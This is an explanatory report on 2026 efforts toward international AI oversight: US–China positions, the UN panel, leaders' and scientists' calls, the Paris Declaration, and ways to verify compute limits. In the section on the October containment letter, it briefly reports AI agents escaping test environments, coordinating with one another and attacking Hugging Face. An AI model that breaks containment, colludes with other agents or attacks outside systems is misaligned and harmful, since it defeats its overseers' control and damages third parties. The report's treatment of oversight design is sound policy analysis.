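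The state could also influence the scientists, as it did with China's delegation to Pugwash. Chinese university presidents today are generally party officials. Scientists who need official goodwill to keep attending meetings abroad have reason to stay close to positions the government can accept, so the language they agree on with foreign colleagues may reflect what the state already tolerated.

The dialogues probably gave an existing group of Chinese advisers better arguments, useful foreign contacts and some of their vocabulary. There is little evidence that they changed any Chinese rule. Rani reached a similar conclusion about the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. In 2025, Singer and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the association could change domestic policy. By their criteria, the 2026 conference made progress in attracting top leaders' attention but not in producing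 concrete commitments.

### Concern or diplomacy

MIRI makes the optimistic case in its memo, concluding from statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists that China has consistently signalled a willingness to cooperate on AI governance since at least 2017. It cites, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

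The list is useful evidence that the position has lasted through years of bad relations with the United States. But MIRI selected statements that support its case, and several come from Yao, Zeng and other academics, who do not speak for the state. MIRI also does not compare the statements with what China requires of its developers. A government that expects Washington to reject global rules can call for them without expecting to be bound by them.

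Sceptics see China's safety talk mainly as diplomacy. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. The 2026 conference also supports this view. China used it to found a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that the real audience was the many countries without frontier developers. A promise of access to AI probably matters more to them than a rule about loss of control, and safety language makes China look responsible when it offers that access.

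Chinese leaders can have diplomatic motives and still be sincerely concerned. Lu points out that a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to address other countries' worries, so ambition could push Chinese leaders towards real measures. They also have their own reasons to worry. Singer and colleagues note that an accident in a Chinese laboratory would trouble the party more than one caused by a foreign product that most Chinese people cannot use. The Politburo also chose AI as the topic of a study session that had no foreign audience, although it published a summary.

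Trump has rejected global rules, so Chinese leaders have not had to choose between a binding agreement and their developers' freedom, which makes it hard to tell which reading is right. Their treatment of open-weight models may be better evidence. In the speech where he warned about loss of control, Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, which Schaefer considers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If the government delayed a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro because of its capabilities, it would be giving up something it values for safety. Arcesati cites media reports that restrictions may be coming, but warns that officials might want them mainly to keep Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

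## The 2026 calls for an international oversight body

Any agreement binding both the United States and China would need someone to check that both complied. In 2026, national leaders, scientists and AI company employees asked governments to build parts of such a body. They disagreed about whether the body should set limits on models, inspect developers or only collect reports of accidents.

### The UN panel's findings

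The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members, including two each from the United States and China, serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, who had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The panel's first findings appeared on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

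The panel found that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they define these thresholds themselves, with no standard tests or outside verification. Government experts mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. The panel wrote that without the kind of independent assessment that drug and aircraft makers face, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

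The panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they regulate, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Capability thresholds are one answer, because states can agree in advance what they will do if a test gives a certain result. The panel did not draw that conclusion. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

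The UN panel's findings on testing closely resemble those of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, so neither report independently confirms the other. The panel adds breadth, since its members come from every region and broadly agreed on the text. It is less clear about what governments still lack. It writes that most of the instruments they need already exist, but also that the institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic".

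Its figures on where AI development is concentrated matter most for the design of an oversight body. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. An inspectorate would therefore have to spend most of its time in the United States and China.

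### What governments wanted in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, academics and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first, Tanner and colleagues report.

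The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and most governments lack the staff to assess a frontier model. A capability threshold is of little use to a government that can't check whether a model exceeds it. An oversight body could combine work on thresholds with building countries' capacity to test models if it trained testers from poorer countries and gave them access to models.

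The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU and warned against a "race to the bottom". In the full text of his remarks, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he defended an independent scientific baseline and called for timely sharing of information about frontier AI. He did not ask for an international threshold or a new agency, although EU law contains a threshold.

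China focused on institutions it could lead. At another UN summit in Geneva that week, the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for testing models. Later in July, at the Shanghai conference where Xi Jinping warned about loss of control, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

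Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants thought the Geneva dialogue had given countries in the global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it is a poor candidate for a permanent oversight body.

### The leaders' call in September

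Governments came closest to the scientists' proposal on 21 September, when a group led by Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) during the General Assembly. The statement called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

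The last phrase contains the main idea of the dialogues since Ditchley, and heads of government signed the text. But they asked states only to "explore" the institution, gave it no power to stop a model, and did not say which capabilities would count.

The first list of signatories covered 20 countries and the European Commission. It included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the list kept growing that week.

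The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They supported international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stronger measures, including requiring developers to get a licence before they start building a system.

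### What AI company employees and researchers asked for

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came first, in July. Its 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies include Amodei, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They believe that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

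The signatories did not ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. That makes the statement easier to sign and harder to violate, since nobody has to say what would trigger the slowdown. Still, industry leaders rarely ask for the means to restrain their own industry. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse. Another, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

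Geoffrey Hinton and senior scientists from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic explained the reasoning in more detail in a white paper on 28 September. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they think a year of advances could happen in weeks once models reach expert level at AI research, because a developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research and to pause some of it. They also list reasons the acceleration may never come: shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs.

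Civil society groups called for a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI Safety Connect wrote the *Statement on RSI 2026*, published on 24 September 2026, with the French organisation CeSIA and The Future Society. Its 22 signatory organisations, including FAR.AI, say governments should limit RSI until developers can do it safely. They point out that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would choose the scope of their own tests and could publish the results.

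Starting from the companies' limits saves time, but those limits measure different things. Even Anthropic's threshold for automated research combines two measures, and setting a common threshold would require resolving such differences first. Checking whether a company has crossed an automated-research threshold would be harder than testing a model's hacking ability, because auditors would need data on the company's staffing and use of computing power, as well as a credible estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI.

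### The October letter on containment

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower proposal for an international body that would set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, and the registry would eventually become public. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The scientists wanted anyone who builds or tests these models to adopt strict standards immediately, before the body exists, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

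The proposal responds to that summer's escapes, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It avoids much of the difficulty of red lines, because inspectors can check whether a test computer has a route to the internet far more easily than whether a model tends to deceive people. A registry would also give regulators a count of failures and near misses from more than one company, which they lack. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who helped draft the letter, said in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) that the drafters had consulted both AI and security researchers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a broader body, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models as well as handle incident reports.

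Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks.

He is right about much of this. OpenAI's test environment failed to isolate the agents, and the company had left the model that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored. Better engineering would have prevented the damage. But the engineering failed against agents that looked for a way out and coordinated with one another, which ordinary faulty software does not do. Weaknesses that such software would never find become serious when a capable program searches for them.

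LeCun's view is also a better argument against red lines than against the October letter. Technical standards and accident registries are meant to deal with engineering failures, and aviation has both. But if he is right, there is less need for an international body, since each country could enforce its own standards. The scientists' best reply is that an escaped model can attack computers in any country, so its victims may live under a government that had no say in how the developer tested it.

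### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, to agree on something more concrete. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a joint declaration that day, as did ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day.

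The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive test results. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which goes further than most existing laws. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", the removal of an open-weight model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The signatories agreed that common incident classifications and rapid alerts are valuable, but promised only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

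The text changed slightly as countries joined. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy from the following day, adds verification, but neither version describes how to verify anything.

CeSIA complained that the declaration was weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limit on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, so the US government was willing to listen.

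### How an international threshold could operate

The leaders' idea of convening states when a model crosses a threshold needs a procedure. A workable one might go like this, using the hypothetical model Heron and the earlier threshold of breaking into a practice network in more than 10 per cent of attempts:

1. States agree on the test, the level and the version of a model that testers must examine, for instance one without its filters.
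2. Heron's developer reports its planned training run to the national authority, which informs the international body.
3. The national AI safety institute tests Heron. If the result is near the threshold, an institute from another country repeats the test.
4. If Heron is over the threshold, the body calls the member states together within a few days.
5. They decide on a response, such as a delayed release and early access for the people who maintain vulnerable software in every member country.

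The third step would cause disputes even among honest testers. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 12 per cent and each institute makes 50 attempts. An institute then has about a 44 per cent chance of seeing five successes or fewer, which puts Heron at or below the threshold. The chance that two institutes reach opposite conclusions is

2 × 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.49

or roughly one in two. The treaty would have to say in advance whether states combine the results, use the higher one or run more attempts. Without such a rule, the developer's government could simply pick the result it preferred.

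### A compute treaty, an audit body or an inspectorate

Treaty designers can avoid this problem by using training computation as the threshold. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes a global limit on the computation used to train any model, which states would lower as methods improve, and a commission to monitor compliance. It would also create a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Instead of banning training above the limit, states could require audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. National AI safety institutes could then order a pause if an audit went badly.

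*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a stricter design. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe applications.

The scientists in the Venice dialogue preferred to leave regulation to each state and have an international body check the regulators. In the version Noema published, the body would eventually set standards for verifying that each state enforces the rules at home, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance. Aviation already works partly this way, since the UN's aviation agency audits national authorities rather than individual airlines.

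Another option is an agency with its own inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

| | Compute treaty with audits | Body that audits regulators | Inspectorate like the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | The size of a training run | A gap in a state's rules or enforcement | Undeclared sites, chips or training runs |
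| Who examines developers | National institutes | National regulators | International inspectors |
| Likely penalty | A pause | Loss of market access | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Main weakness | Misses efficient models | Slow, and trusts national regulators | Needs the most access to secret sites |

Another weakness of the last column is that the United States and China can both veto Security Council decisions, so an inspectorate that caught either country cheating could not count on the council to impose a punishment. A body that audits regulators is the easiest to start with because states give up the least, but it would probably be the slowest to detect cheating.

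Lowering a compute limit also makes it harder to enforce. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as in the earlier example, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. The cost of a run at the limit would drop from about $112 million to about $4 million, which many more organisations could afford.

### Verifying an agreement

The scientists in Venice had asked for research on verification because governments will not restrain their own developers if they suspect a rival is cheating. A system for checking compliance with compute limits would combine four kinds of evidence.

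Under a system of declared sites, each state would list its large data centres, with their owners, chips and electricity supply, and other states would check the list against satellite images and power records. A developer needs about 26,000 H100 chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these draw 36 megawatts, which is hard to hide. At the lowered limit of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a run would need only 1.3 megawatts and fewer than 1,000 chips, which would fit into an ordinary commercial building.

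**Chip records.** Advanced chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies make them. According to the United Nations panel, a single supplier has at least 80 per cent of the market at several steps of production, including ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for manufacturing and Nvidia for design. Factories could record each chip's serial number, and owners could report every sale, loss and disposal. These records would have to be nearly complete. If factories had made 2 million suitable chips and owners could account for 98.5 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough for a secret training run at the higher limit. Nobody kept such records for many of the chips already in use, and Chinese factories would also have to take part.

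Inspectors visit declared sites and check randomly chosen serial numbers. If somebody had secretly removed 1.5 per cent of the chips, 200 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Counting chips requires permission to enter but little new technology. However, inspectors can't count chips at a site they don't know about, and they can't tell from a full count what the chips are doing.

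Monitoring power use and network traffic can show whether a data centre is training a model. The experimental software described earlier was right 95 per cent of the time when nobody was trying to fool it. Suppose inspectors used it on 1,000 sites, ten of which were training models in secret, and it misclassified 5 per cent of each group. It would flag nine or ten of the secret training sites and about 50 of the others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The software could help inspectors decide where to look, but it couldn't prove a violation. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

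Inspectors could also ask a developer to save copies of a model during training. They would pick two consecutive copies, rerun the training from the first on a trusted machine and check whether the result matched the second. This would catch a developer that lied about how it had trained the model. It would also give inspectors access to the developer's code and data, so the parties would need a sealed facility that they both trusted. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between machines, and a developer might use that allowance to hide cheating.

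Chips can provide some evidence themselves. The H100 can already sign a statement about the software it is running, a feature meant to reassure cloud customers. A chip could also show roughly where it is by replying quickly to a signal. Nothing travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the sender. That can be enough to identify the country, but not the building. A state that controls the chips could open them and try to extract the secret keys, and manufacturers have not shown that their products would withstand this.

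| Method | What it can show | What states can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Where the large data centres are | Start at once, though small sites will escape |
| Chip records | How many chips are missing | Track new chips, with gaps for old ones |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present | Start as soon as governments agree |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether a site is probably training | Use it to choose sites for inspection |
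| Repeating part of a run | Whether the developer's account is true | Run trials, which need a secure shared facility |
| Checks built into chips | Software and rough location | Deter companies, but not a determined state |

States could therefore verify a limit on very large training runs fairly soon, if they wanted to. A capability threshold would be much harder to verify. Inspectors would need access to the model and a test that the model could not recognise, and they would have to find out about models that companies keep for internal use. Research on automating AI may leave even fewer traces, because much of it consists of small experiments.

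### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with nuclear weapons is attractive because both technologies depend on scarce materials or equipment. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, and a small group of suppliers can see who is buying them. The IAEA is also a useful model because it helps countries with nuclear power and medicine in exchange for inspections to check that they use nuclear technology only for those purposes. An AI agency could offer testing skills and computing power on similar terms, which should appeal to the governments that ranked capacity-building first in Geneva.

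The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Physics keeps that figure steady, whereas the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two thirds every year. Inspectors can measure plutonium with instruments, but a model's measured abilities depend on who tests it and how. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can also be copied, so restricting access to the chips that trained a model achieves very little once somebody steals or publishes its weights.

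The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a less encouraging precedent for an AI agency than advocates sometimes suggest. The IAEA opened in 1957, but most states did not have to accept inspections of all their nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Even then, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and the agency learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. States then gave inspectors wider rights to look beyond declared sites. An AI agency would need those rights from the beginning, and would have to become effective in much less than 13 years.

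The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and it exempts them from the full inspections that other members accept. An AI agreement would have to fully inspect the leading countries, because they have the most dangerous models. A better precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their bases and stationed monitors outside a missile factory on each side. Those inspectors had a simpler task than AI inspectors would, because they were counting large objects that had no commercial use and that both governments had agreed to destroy.

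### States that stay outside

India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has still been useful, because most countries stayed in and a weapons programme takes years and a lot of equipment. An AI agreement might survive without a few small countries for the same reason, at least while frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips.

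The proposed body could not survive without the United States. Even if every country other than the United States and China had signed the September call, an agreement among them would cover only about 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. If China joined as well, three quarters would still be outside the agreement. Members that delayed their own models would fall further behind, and American companies would have another reason to oppose US membership.

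The others have some leverage. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration, is home to ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. Frontier developers also want to keep selling in the EU. Members could refuse to buy from companies in countries that stayed outside, as the Venice and Beijing scientists suggested, but they would lose the best models and risk American retaliation. They also could not stop their own citizens from downloading open-weight models published in those countries.

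Some treaties take effect only once certain states have joined. This protects members from restraining themselves alone, but it gives each of those states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries to ratify it and has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Governments still built most of its monitoring network, which has more than 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* similarly asked for tools to be developed before anyone has agreed to use them. The American government could support that work without accepting any limit on American AI developers.
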